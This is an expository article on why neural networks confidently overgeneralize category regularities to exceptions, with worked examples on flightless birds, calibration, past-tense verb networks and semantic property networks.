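# Confident errors on exceptions to learned category regularities in neural networks

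## Regularities, exceptions and confidence

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, example by example, to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Much of what a network learns this way is what is usually true, such as that English verbs take "-ed" in the past tense, birds fly and dogs have four legs. A *regularity* is a pattern that holds for most members of a category in the training data. An *exception* is a member for which the regularity is false, such as the verb "go" or a penguin. A network *overgeneralizes* when it applies the regularity to an exception, for example by outputting "goed" or answering that penguins fly. Researchers have documented this error in past-tense networks, models of animal properties, image classifiers, game-playing agents, and language and vision models asked about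 rare facts, surnames, penguins or altered animals.

Birds are a useful running example. About 11,000 species are alive today, and just over 60 cannot fly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses an imaginary world with 100 species, of which 97 fly and three do not.

Being an exception is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured this as the probability that a network classifies an item correctly after training on n other examples but not on the item itself. An ordinary chair has many similar neighbours with the same label, so the probability is high even when n is small. For the Iron Throne, which has almost none, it stays low even when n is large. A rocking chair falls somewhere between. An item's *typicality* is how closely it resembles the rest of its category. Items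 with very low typicality usually require *memorization*, meaning that the network classifies them correctly only if it has trained on those exact examples.

Exceptions overlap only partly with the *long tail*, the many items or facts that each appear only a few times in the training data, though the two are easy to confuse. Penguins are exceptions to the rule that birds fly but appear often in children's books, while an obscure warbler rarely appears in the data but flies like nearly every other bird.

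Training data alone never determines how to treat a new case. Suppose a network has seen sparrows, gulls and ducks, which fly, and penguins, which do not. "Birds fly unless they are penguins" and "birds fly if their wings are large for their weight" both fit these examples exactly, but only the first predicts that kiwis fly. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over the other is its *inductive bias*. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defines it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. In large networks, this bias usually favors some solutions without ruling out the others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. One way to create it is regularization, which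 penalizes complicated solutions during training.

The preferred rule can be the wrong one. If every flying bird in a set of training photographs has sky behind it, sky is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in training but is not what the task is about. A network that relies on it will *misgeneralize*, meaning that it will behave competently in new situations but follow a rule other than the intended one.

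### Where 97% comes from

A network that predicts whether a bird flies first computes a raw score, the logit t, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 3.48 gives 97%. When there are more than two possible answers, the softmax function converts their scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to one.

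Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) writes as −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). For example, let y be 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that does not, and let p be the network's probability that the bird flies. If p is 97%, the loss is about 0.03 for a sparrow and about 3.5 for a penguin.

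The slope of this loss with respect to the logit is simply p − y. Each flying bird therefore pushes the logit up with force 1 − p, and each flightless bird pushes it down with force p. Now take the crudest possible network, with one weight that all birds share and hence one p for all of them, and let e be the fraction of exceptions. The weight stops moving when the pushes balance:

(1 − e)(1 − p) = e × p, which gives p = 1 − e.

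With e = 0.03 and training starting at p = 0.5, the upward push on the weight is initially 0.485 and the downward push is 0.015. At p = 0.9, they are 0.097 and 0.027. At p = 0.97, both are 0.029, so the weight stops changing. Each flightless bird then pushes about 32 times as hard as each flying one, but there are about 32 times as many flying birds. The 97% is therefore the best this network can do, not a sign that training ended too early or that the data lacked penguins.

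Adding a second weight that applies only to penguins changes the outcome. Suppose the three flightless species are all penguins. No flying bird pushes the new weight up, so it keeps falling, and the penguins' probability of flight eventually approaches zero. That probability rises at first, because the initial net push on the shared weight is 0.47 upward, while the push on the penguin weight is only 0.015 downward. Regularization can also stop the penguin weight's fall early, because a large weight that affects only 3% of cases has to reduce the loss by more than the penalty it adds.

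### Evidence against the default

In a network with many features, the shared weight acts as a prior, the odds of flight before any evidence about the particular bird, which here are 97 to 3. Suppose the network cannot identify a bird but detects stubby wings, which are ten times more likely in a flightless bird than in a flying one. Bayes' rule multiplies the flightless side by ten, so the odds become 97 to 30 and the probability of flight is 97/127, or about 76%.

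Stubby wings are strong evidence that a bird is flightless, but "flies" is still the better answer. In this example, only a feature more than 32 times as likely in flightless birds as in flying ones would change that. Exceptions are rarer among real birds, with 60-odd flightless species out of 11,000. The prior odds of flight are then about 180 to 1, and a bird with the same stubby wings still has about a 95% probability of flying.

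This reasoning is correct, and 76% is the right figure for the small world given only the wings. The network errs when it treats decisive evidence, such as the word "penguin", as if it were another ten-to-one hint.

### Measuring confidence

*Confidence* is how strongly a model favours its answer. For a yes-or-no output, the probability p measures it directly. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their confidence can be measured in several ways. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of false answers, uses the probability of the answer's first token and the margin, which is the gap in probability between the two likeliest first tokens. Both measures depend on wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have different first tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025)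 deals with this by sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the confidence. The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compares this method with several others.

For the stubby-winged bird, a 76% probability of "flies" corresponds to a margin of about 0.53 and to roughly 15 "flies" answers in 20 samples. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, as many set-ups do, all 20 answers are "flies".

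Stated confidence ratings need particular caution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models, small open models from 2024, on factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence barely correlated with agreement across sampled answers or with a classifier reading the model's internal state (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086). Ratings from 0 to 100 also barely correlated with ratings on a five-word scale (0.126). Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and on 27% of those questions the same model declined to answer when wrong answers lost points. Larger models may do better, but a stated confidence of 95 is not the same measurement as an output probability of 0.95.

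### Why the average looks fine

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right, over a stated set of cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

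The one-weight network gets a perfect calibration score because all 100 species land in the same bin, where its average confidence and accuracy are both 97%. Within that bin, though, the network is wrong about three species despite its high confidence.

| Species | Number | Confidence in "flies" | "Flies" is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 97% | 97% | none |
| Flying | 97 | 97% | 100% | 3 points too low |
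| Flightless | 3 | 97% | 0% | 97 points too high |

The errors cancel exactly in the average, because 97 × 0.03 = 3 × 0.97. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) defines the error that averaging hides as δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x], the expected difference between the outcome Y and the confidence f(X) for a particular input x. Here δ is +0.03 for a sparrow and −0.97 for a penguin.

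Ordinary training tends to produce this kind of average calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that a model is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its output probabilities would reduce the loss much. If a model were 70% confident and right 60% of the time, lowering those confidences would reduce the loss, so thorough training should already have made that adjustment. However, they also give an example in which even logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, ends up badly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models, which have learned only to predict text, but not reliably after reinforcement learning had turned them into assistants, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Present-day chatbots may therefore not be calibrated even on average.

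Calibration error can also be low because confidence barely varies. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison on 842 questions, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement across samples (0.037 against 0.070), because after adjustment it stayed near the overall accuracy. Agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The bird network is the extreme case, since it has zero calibration error but cannot separate penguins from sparrows.

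The obvious remedy is to require calibration within subgroups. *Multicalibration* requires this for every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which medicine is a listed topic, so the scores must also be right on average for medical questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead searched for badly calibrated regions without a list, in 48 pairings of twelve language models with four benchmarks. In 18 pairings, the worst region had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall figure, and those regions held 41% of the test examples on average. This is good evidence that averages conceal large errors. It is weaker evidence about exceptions, because the method penalizes very small neighbourhoods to avoid fitting noise, which makes an isolated exception, such as a penguin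 among other birds, hard to find.

A fair test of a network's confidence uses groups that can be identified from the input, such as penguins or birds with stubby wings. "Flightless birds" is a group defined by the answer, so any uncertain forecaster will look overconfident on it, just as a 30% forecast of rain looks too low on every day when it rained. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* gives some reason for optimism about groups identified from the input. Its main result is that minimizing loss makes large networks calibrated within such groups as well as overall, so a large network that has seen many penguins ought to get penguins right.

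### Never seen, not retained, overridden

When a network answers "flies" with 97% confidence for a flightless bird, we cannot tell from the output alone which of three quite different explanations is correct.

The exception may never have been in the training data. If a network has no information about the kakapo, a flightless parrot, except that it is a bird, then 97% confidence that it can fly is reasonable, though wrong, because most birds can. Kalai and colleagues analyse the harder case of facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, for which there is no good default guess. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

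The network may instead have seen the exception and not retained it. The one-weight network cannot retain the penguin because it has nowhere to store an exception. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether language models had stored a fact by giving them the Wikipedia text that leads up to it and checking whether they could supply the fact. The one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 failed on 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-weight version failed on 23%. Training sets for language models nearly always include Wikipedia, so the smaller model had probably seen most of the facts it could not supply.

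In the remaining situation, the correct information is stored in the weights or visible in the question or picture, but the regularity overrides it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them when the question came without its original context. Simhi and colleagues changed the prompt for questions that smaller models had answered correctly six times out of six, and the models then got 3 to 14% of them wrong. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful. Between 9 and 43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

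These experiments show that a model can hold a fact and confidently output something else, but not that a regularity was responsible, and nothing about the Arctic fox suggests one was. Showing that a regularity overrode a fact requires evidence that the fact was available and that the wrong answers match what is usual for the category more often than chance or ordinary forgetting would produce.

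## Irregular verbs: networks that say "goed"

About 180 English verbs form their past tense without adding "-ed" (Marcus, 1996, *Why do children say "breaked"?*). Young children often say "went" for months before they first say "goed". Linguists call this error *overregularization*, and for decades they treated it as prime evidence that children learn rules, because children are unlikely to have copied "goed" from their parents. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that makes the same error but contains no rule. The network first got common irregular verbs right, then came to favour regular forms such as "gived", and finally recovered. Because the network had earlier got these verbs right, its errors are unusually direct evidence of a regularity overriding an exception.

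### The 1986 network

The network takes the sound of a verb's stem and outputs the sound of its past tense. To fit words of any length into a fixed set of inputs, Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes "start-k-a", "k-a-m" and "a-m-end". Their 35 sounds make 42,875 possible triples, too many for the computers of the time, so they described the triples by coarser features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the mouth. Each triple switches on 16 of 460 features, plus some similar ones, so that what the network learns about one verb also applies to verbs that sound like it. The output uses the same 460 features, and each input connects to each output through its own weight.

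An output unit switches on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of (net − θ)/T, where net is the sum of the weights from the active inputs, θ is the unit's threshold, and T, fixed at 200, sets how random the outputs are. If a unit stays off when it should be on, the learning rule adds 1 to the weight from every active input and subtracts 1 from the threshold. If it comes on when it should be off, the rule does the reverse. If the unit is right, nothing changes.

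Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular (come, get, give, take, go, have, make and feel), for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. They kept 86 rarer verbs for testing.

The closest measure of the network's confidence is "response strength". Rumelhart and McClelland had four candidate forms, for example "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", compete to account for the network's active output features, and scored each by its share. During the first ten rounds of training, the correct forms of the common irregular verbs rose above 0.5, while the incorrect "-ed" forms fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. After the 410 new verbs were added, the "-ed" forms were together stronger than the correct ones from about round 11 to round 30, and then the correct forms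 slowly overtook them again. A plot of performance against training is therefore U-shaped. Response strength shows that the network favored "gived", but it is only a rough stand-in for a probability, so it is hard to say how confident the network was.

The 86 test verbs included 14 irregular ones that the network had not been trained on. For nine of these, the only strong response was a regular form, such as "catched" or "digged". The network also produced "wept" and "clung", alongside "weeped" and "clinged", because it had learned smaller patterns from verbs like "sleep" and "swing". These errors are reasonable guesses for unseen verbs, but the errors between rounds 11 and 30 are more interesting because training supplied the correct answer in every round.

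Rumelhart and McClelland used a much smaller network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, to show how this happens. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8, which makes 18 patterns. The rule is to copy the first two units and swap 7 with 8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. After 20 lessons on the exception and one regular pattern, the network set each output correctly close to 90% of the time. After ten rounds of all 18 patterns, it wrongly swapped the 7 in the exception for an 8. After 40 rounds it still got that part of the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. Only one lesson in 18 taught the exception, and the network began to accommodate it only once it made very few errors on the other 17 patterns. Networks that learn facts about animals also learn broad distinctions before fine ones,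 and some models of rules with exceptions are now simple enough to solve on paper.

### Did the training schedule draw the curve?

Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) is the longest critique of the network. They pointed out that the network's dip begins exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training set jumps from 20% to 80%. The same network could produce almost any curve if it were given a different sequence of verbs. To explain children's errors, the training schedule therefore has to match what children experience, and Pinker and Prince argued that it does not. In speech samples from three children across five stages of development, the share of regular verbs stayed near 50% before, during and after the first overregularizations. One of the children, Eve, heard about three uses of irregular verbs for every use of a regular one, whereas each round of the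 network's later training contained four regular verbs for every irregular one.

They also argued from plurals. Only four of the 25 most frequent concrete nouns in a standard word count are irregular, so no child goes through a stage in which irregular plurals dominate. Yet one of the children, Adam, said "feet" nine times in the recordings before his first "foots".

The 50% figure is questionable because a small sample of speech misses rare verbs, which are mostly regular. In *Overregularization*, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) re-estimated the children's whole vocabularies with methods that account for words missing from the samples. By the age of five, around 70% of the verbs that Adam and another child, Sarah, knew were regular. But that share grew gradually, and its growth did not correspond to the errors.

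Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman responded by varying the vocabulary. In *Token Frequency and Phonological Predictability in a Pattern Association Network*, they changed how often verbs appeared and how well a verb's sound predicted its past tense. In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (1991), they trained a network with an extra layer between input and output on four kinds of change, which were arbitrary (like "go" to "went"), none (like "hit"), a new vowel, and a suffix. Individual verbs still went from right to wrong and back again, even though the vocabulary was fixed from the start. The network got arbitrary pairs right only when they were few and appeared often. Two years later, in *From rote learning to system building*, they enlarged the vocabulary gradually. The network treated each verb separately at first, then began to extend "-ed" to new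 verbs once the vocabulary had reached a critical mass.

This refutes the claim that a single network needs a sudden jump in its training to get worse at irregular verbs. It doesn't explain why children start making these errors when they do. Marcus and colleagues found that the errors appear at about the age when a child stops leaving out the past tense ("yesterday I come"). Neither kind of network models this change, because every training example already includes the verb's past tense.

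### Types and tokens

A *type* is a distinct verb and a *token* is one use of it, so "went, went, walked" contains three tokens of two types. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, treats token frequency as a measure of experience with one item and type frequency as a measure of how varied the contexts are. In a network that learns from its errors, the two frequencies have opposite effects on an irregular verb.

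The higher an irregular verb's token frequency, the sooner a network stops regularizing it. The bird network with one shared weight and one penguin weight shows this if the shared weight now favours "-ed" for every verb and "go" has its own weight, which starts at zero. Suppose the shared weight has settled at 3.48, which gives "goed" an initial probability of 97%, and stays there. Each example of "went" lowers the weight for "go" by the step size times the current probability of "goed". With a step size of 0.1, "went" becomes the likelier answer after about 45 examples. A verb that comes up ten times a day reaches that point within a week, while one that comes up once a week needs most of a year.

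If the shared weight gave "-ed" only 80%, about 21 meetings would be enough, so anything that strengthens the shared weight keeps irregular verbs at risk for longer. Repeating a regular verb barely strengthens it, because once the network gets "looked" right, further uses produce almost no error and hardly change any weight. A hundred new regular verbs, each with its own sounds, strengthen it more, because each starts with an error that the shared weight can reduce. In the 1986 network, they also strengthen the links to "-ed" from nearly every input feature, including those that "go" and "give" use.

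Children's errors fit the first half of this well. The more often parents used an irregular past tense, the less often the child overregularized it. Marcus and colleagues report a correlation of −0.45 for Abe, the child who made the most errors, and −0.55 for 18 other children pooled. Abe got the past tense of "say" wrong 3 times out of 280 and the past tense of "draw" wrong 6 times out of 7.

If regular and irregular verbs share one network, regular verbs that rhyme with an irregular one should pull it towards "-ed". Across ten children, the average correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Irregular verbs that rhyme and change in the same way did protect each other from "-ed", with an average correlation of −0.08. Marcus and colleagues concluded that memory for irregular verbs works like a network and that the regular ending does not. Both correlations are very small,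 however, so the difference between them is weak evidence for this conclusion.

### How often children say "goed"

The published version of the study, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from 83 children. The median child used a regular form 2.5% of the time. The detailed figures below come from the 1990 version.

| Learner | How often the regular form appeared |
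|---|---|
| Median child | 2.5% of irregular past tenses |
| Adam, worst month | 6% |
| Sarah, worst month | 12% |
| Eve, worst month | 21% |
| Abe, all recordings | 23% |
| Abe, worst month | about 50% |
| 1986 network, rounds 11–30 | stronger than the correct form, on average |
| 1986 network, 14 unseen irregular verbs | the only strong response for 9 |

On these figures, the network overregularized far more than nearly any child. The comparison is a little unfair because the network's figures are response strengths and the children's are counts of spoken words. But even Abe, at his worst, overregularized only about as much as the network did when its performance dipped.

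A rate over all tokens can also hide errors on rare verbs, just as average calibration hid the errors on penguins. A few very common verbs supply most of the tokens, and children overregularize those verbs least. Abe's overall rate was 23%, but he used "-ed" at least once with 89% of the irregular verbs in his recordings. Michael Maratsos argued in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that overall rates would be low for most children even if they regarded "goed" as a genuine alternative to "went". On this analysis, Abe, Adam and Sarah all went through substantial periods of overregularization. The low median is therefore good evidence that children do not replace "went" with "goed" wholesale, but weaker evidence about how they treat verbs they seldom hear.

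### Words, rules and a limit on exceptions

Pinker and Prince thought the mind uses two systems, a view Pinker sets out in general form in *Words and Rules*. In their account, an associative memory holds irregular forms, and a separate rule can add "-ed" to any verb. The speaker looks for a stored form first, and finding "went" blocks the rule. If recall fails, the rule applies and the child says "goed". The 1986 network makes the same error without a failure of recall. The evidence for "went" and the evidence for "-ed" add up on the same units, and there is more evidence for "-ed".

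The two accounts differ most clearly on new regular verbs. A rule that applies to any verb should handle even odd-sounding ones, and adults readily add "-ed" to invented verbs such as "ploamph". The 1986 network gave the correct form as its only strong response for just 48 of 72 new regular verbs. It had no strong response for "jump" or "pump", and for "mail" one of its responses was "membled". These failures were the most damaging evidence against that network, but they turned out not to be evidence against networks in general.

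The two-system account doesn't explain how a child decides that "-ed" is a rule when so many common verbs break it. The linguist Charles Yang proposed an answer, the Tolerance Principle, and developed it in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016). Under this principle, a rule that covers N items survives only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions. Yang derives the limit from search time, assuming that speakers check stored forms in order of frequency and that the verb at rank r is 1/r times as common as the top one. If all N verbs are stored, the average search takes about N/ln N steps. With a rule, a speaker has to check every exception before applying it, so a regular verb takes as many steps as there are exceptions. Storing every verb is therefore faster once there are more than N/ln N exceptions.

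The 1986 network was trained on 420 verbs, 84 of which were exceptions to the "-ed" rule. Yang's principle allows at most 69 exceptions for that many verbs, since 420/ln 420 is 69.5. A learner that followed the principle and knew exactly those verbs would not extend "-ed" to new ones, but the network did so readily. Networks of this kind have no such threshold, and each added exception only weakens the regularity a little.

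Data from real children are also hard to reconcile with Yang's principle. Marcus and colleagues cite a list of verbs used by first-grade children, with 418 regular and 108 irregular. The principle allows a rule covering 526 verbs at most 83 exceptions, yet six-year-olds certainly add "-ed" to new verbs. The principle could still hold if the children also knew some 200 regular verbs that they happened not to say, which is quite possible. A test of the principle therefore depends heavily on who counts the vocabulary and how.

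### Later networks and invented words

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the debate, although language researchers had by then adopted the network's core ideas. The debate reopened when better networks became available. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the stem sound by sound and a second writes out the past tense, on about 4,000 English verbs. It learned nearly all of its training verbs, including the irregular ones, and got about 99% of new regular verbs right, so it no longer had the "membled" problem. Its accuracy did not follow a large U-shaped curve over training as a whole, but individual irregular verbs switched between right and wrong.

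Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network's preferences on invented verbs resembled people's. In 2019, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the network many times from different random starting points and found that the resemblance varied a good deal between runs. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as one participant in an experiment, the network matched human answers less well than an older rule-based model. This is a strong criticism of the network as a model of people, but the 2018 result still shows that one network can store a regularity and its exceptions together.

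*Compositionality Decomposed* (Hupkes et al., 2020) tested transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of symbols. Certain pairs of instructions were exceptions, with a meaning that did not follow from the parts. Although the exceptions were in the training data from the start, the transformer gave the regular answer for most of them early in training, close to 90% at the peak. It did this more often than the two older kinds of network tested. It learned the exceptions later, provided they were common enough. The experiment did not measure confidence, but it shows the 1986 pattern in a modern architecture with no change in the training data to cause it.

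"Went" is so common in training text that "goed" is no longer a useful test, so researchers use invented words, which no model can have memorized. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4 and Grok 3, and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models were about as accurate as people, and did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. The researchers attribute this difference between languages to the amount of training text rather than to grammatical complexity. But the two hypotheses predict the same ranking except for the order of Greek and Catalan, so the evidence for preferring one is slight. The invented nouns were real ones with a consonant changed, such as "rospital" and "bocket", so a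 model could get "rospitals" either from a general rule or by analogy with "hospitals".

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tried to remove such analogies. They taught people and several small language models an invented verb using only active sentences of the form "the X has always blorked the Y", then tested whether the learners could identify who did what in "the Y has always been blorked by the X". In one experiment the X's were white things and the Y's were red things, a pairing that fits no English verb. People did about as well on the passive sentences as on the active ones, but every model did worse. The result was the same when the nouns were buildings and vehicles, which fit rare verbs such as "shelter". The models succeeded only when the nouns were people and drinks, so that "blork" could mean something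 like "drink".

This error is the opposite of "goed". Nearly every English verb that takes an object has a passive, but the models failed to extend that regularity to a new verb. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights. Wilson and Frank taught the verb by training the models further on active sentences, which may have tied it to the active form. A large current model given "blorked" in its prompt might well do better.

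## Property networks that say a salmon can fly

Networks that learn facts about plants and animals go through the same U-shaped curve as the verb networks, even when their training data stay the same. David Rumelhart, who had also worked on the 1986 past-tense network, created the original network of this kind. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, trained several versions of it to study how children acquire concepts. A simpler related network can be solved mathematically, so researchers can calculate when it gets an exception wrong and for how long.

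### A pine with leaves

Rumelhart's network answers questions such as "what can a canary do?" One input unit stands for the item (canary) and another for the type of question ("is a", "is", "can" or "has"). The item unit feeds a layer of eight units whose activity is the network's internal description of the canary. This layer and the question unit feed a second hidden layer, which feeds one output unit for each possible answer. For "canary can", the right answers are grow, move, fly and sing. The inputs don't indicate that a canary is more like a robin than a rose, so the network has to learn this from the answers.

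The network learns broad distinctions first. In their 2007 *Précis* of the book, Rogers and McClelland describe a version trained on eight items. After 50 rounds of training, its internal descriptions of all eight were nearly the same. After 100 rounds it separated plants from animals, but its description of the oak was still closer to that of the rose than to that of the pine. By round 150 it distinguished trees, flowers, birds and fish from one another.

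Rogers and McClelland then enlarged the set to 21 items and followed two exceptions, the pine and the canary. The pine is the only plant in the set without leaves, and the canary is the only animal that can sing. Confidence here is the output unit's activation, which runs from 0 to 1 and serves as a rough probability. By round 1,500, training had corrected the network 150 times on the pine, yet its output for "pine has leaves" was still high. Its output for "canary can sing" was still close to zero. By then it correctly answered that canaries fly and that pines have no legs. Both errors faded as the network's descriptions of the pine and the canary moved away from those of their neighbours.

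Psychologists call beliefs like these *illusory correlations*. In one study, children who saw a photograph of an echidna, a furry-looking animal, said it could move because it had feet, even though they agreed that they could see no feet in the picture. Some psychologists took this as evidence that children reason from a theory of what makes animals move. When Rogers and McClelland gave their network only the fact that a new animal had fur, it also produced high outputs for legs and movement, which the furry animals in its training shared. Children may still have such theories, but the error alone is weak evidence for them. Legs are also a sensible guess for an unfamiliar furry animal, whereas training had repeatedly contradicted the network's prediction that the pine had leaves.

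The pine error can't be due only to leaves being common in the training set, because Rogers and McClelland got a similar effect when every property was equally common. They gave a network 16 items with six properties each, and each property belonged to exactly four items. Half of the properties came in bundles, so that an item with one property in a bundle had all of them, and the rest were scattered across the items. The network learned the bundled properties much faster. A weight change that helps the network learn a bundled property of one item also helps it with similar items, so these changes add up. A change that helps with a scattered property usually causes errors on similar items, and training on those items then undoes it.

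### Splitting the facts into modes

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) simplified this kind of network enough to solve its learning exactly. Their version has two layers of weights and no sigmoid, so each output is a plain weighted sum. One of their examples has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each with its own input unit. All four grow, the canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

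These facts fit in a table with seven rows for the properties and four columns for the items, with a 1 for each true fact and a 0 for each false one. Apart from a scale factor, this table is also the matrix of correlations between items and properties, which is all that drives learning in this network. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simpler patterns, or modes:

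Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

Each v gives the items' positions on some distinction, each u gives the properties that go with it, and the singular value s is the mode's strength. The strongest mode here covers what all four living things share (s = √7, or about 2.65). The next separates animals from plants (s = √3, or about 1.73). Of the last two, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose, each with a strength of 1.

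Each mode adds s × u × v to the prediction for one property of one item. For "salmon can fly", the mode for all living things adds 2.65 × 0.19 × 0.5, which is 0.25. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, and the bird–fish mode subtracts 0.5 because the salmon and the canary are at opposite ends of it. If the network learned each mode completely before beginning the next, its predictions for "can fly" would be as follows.

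| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| And animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| And bird–fish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each wrong prediction in the table equals the fraction of a category's members that can fly, which is 0.25 for living things and 0.5 for animals. The network predicts 0.5 for the salmon because it does not yet distinguish the salmon from the canary.

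### Why strong modes come first

A mode's signal passes through both layers. If its weight is c in the first layer and d in the second, the mode's current strength is a = cd. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes c in proportion to d(s − cd) and d in proportion to c(s − cd). When the two weights start out equal, this gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time scale set by the learning rate. At first a hardly grows, because the push on each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. Growth then speeds up and levels off as a approaches s, which makes an S-shaped curve. Saxe and colleagues show that a mode with starting strength ε needs a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). Apart from the logarithm, learning time is proportional to 1/s.

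If every mode starts at 0.0001, the three modes that affect flying reach half their final strength at 1.9τ, 2.8τ and 4.6τ. The network's prediction that the salmon can fly climbs to about 0.43 and then falls back to zero. The peak is below 0.5 because the bird–fish mode begins to grow before the animal–plant mode has finished, and smaller starting weights would bring it closer to 0.5. The total error over all items and properties never rises during this time, because learning what animals have in common improves enough other predictions to outweigh the growing error on this one.

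In a network with a single layer of weights, by contrast, modes that start at zero follow s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so at any moment all of them have completed the same fraction of their growth. Halfway through, the prediction for "salmon can fly" is 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.25 = 0, and it is zero at every other time too. Saxe and colleagues prove that every prediction in such a network moves steadily from its starting value to the right answer, so the network never shows an illusory correlation.

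That proof assumes items share no inputs. The two-weight bird network and the 1986 verb network also had a single layer, but both overgeneralized for a while because penguins shared a weight with sparrows and similar-sounding verbs shared inputs. A regularity can spread to an exception only if the two share something, which can be either an input or a hidden layer.

### Typicality, and errors that stay

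The network gives the salmon only even odds of flying because the example contains just two animals. The same theory predicts a much more confident error in the imaginary world of 100 bird species, 97 of which fly. Each species has its own input, and all the birds share nine other properties, such as feathers and a beak. The decomposition then has only two modes, a general bird mode with a strength of 31.5 and a mode with a strength of 1.6 that separates flying from flightless species. A network that has learned only the bird mode predicts 0.98 for "can fly" when the species flies and 0.88 when it does not.

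The gap between 0.98 and 0.88 reflects typicality. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its entry in v. The mode's contribution to the output is s × u × v, so a more typical item gets a stronger response for every property linked to that mode. The flightless species have nine of the ten bird properties, so they are about 10% less typical than the others and get a response about 10% weaker. This makes the network slightly less accurate on "has feathers" and slightly more accurate on "can fly", though its prediction for "can fly" is still far too high.

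The flying–flightless mode is weak because it accounts for only one property in three species. If just one species were flightless, the mode's strength would be 0.94. With three flightless species and starting strengths of 0.0001, the network takes about 15 times as long to learn this mode as the bird mode.

How often the exception appears also matters. Suppose the correction for one species is a mode by itself, with final size k, and the species supplies a fraction f of its usual number of examples. Its weights then get f times as many pushes, and the growth equation becomes

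τ da/dt = 2fa(k − a).

The final value is still k, so the network can eventually get the species right, but a species that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn.

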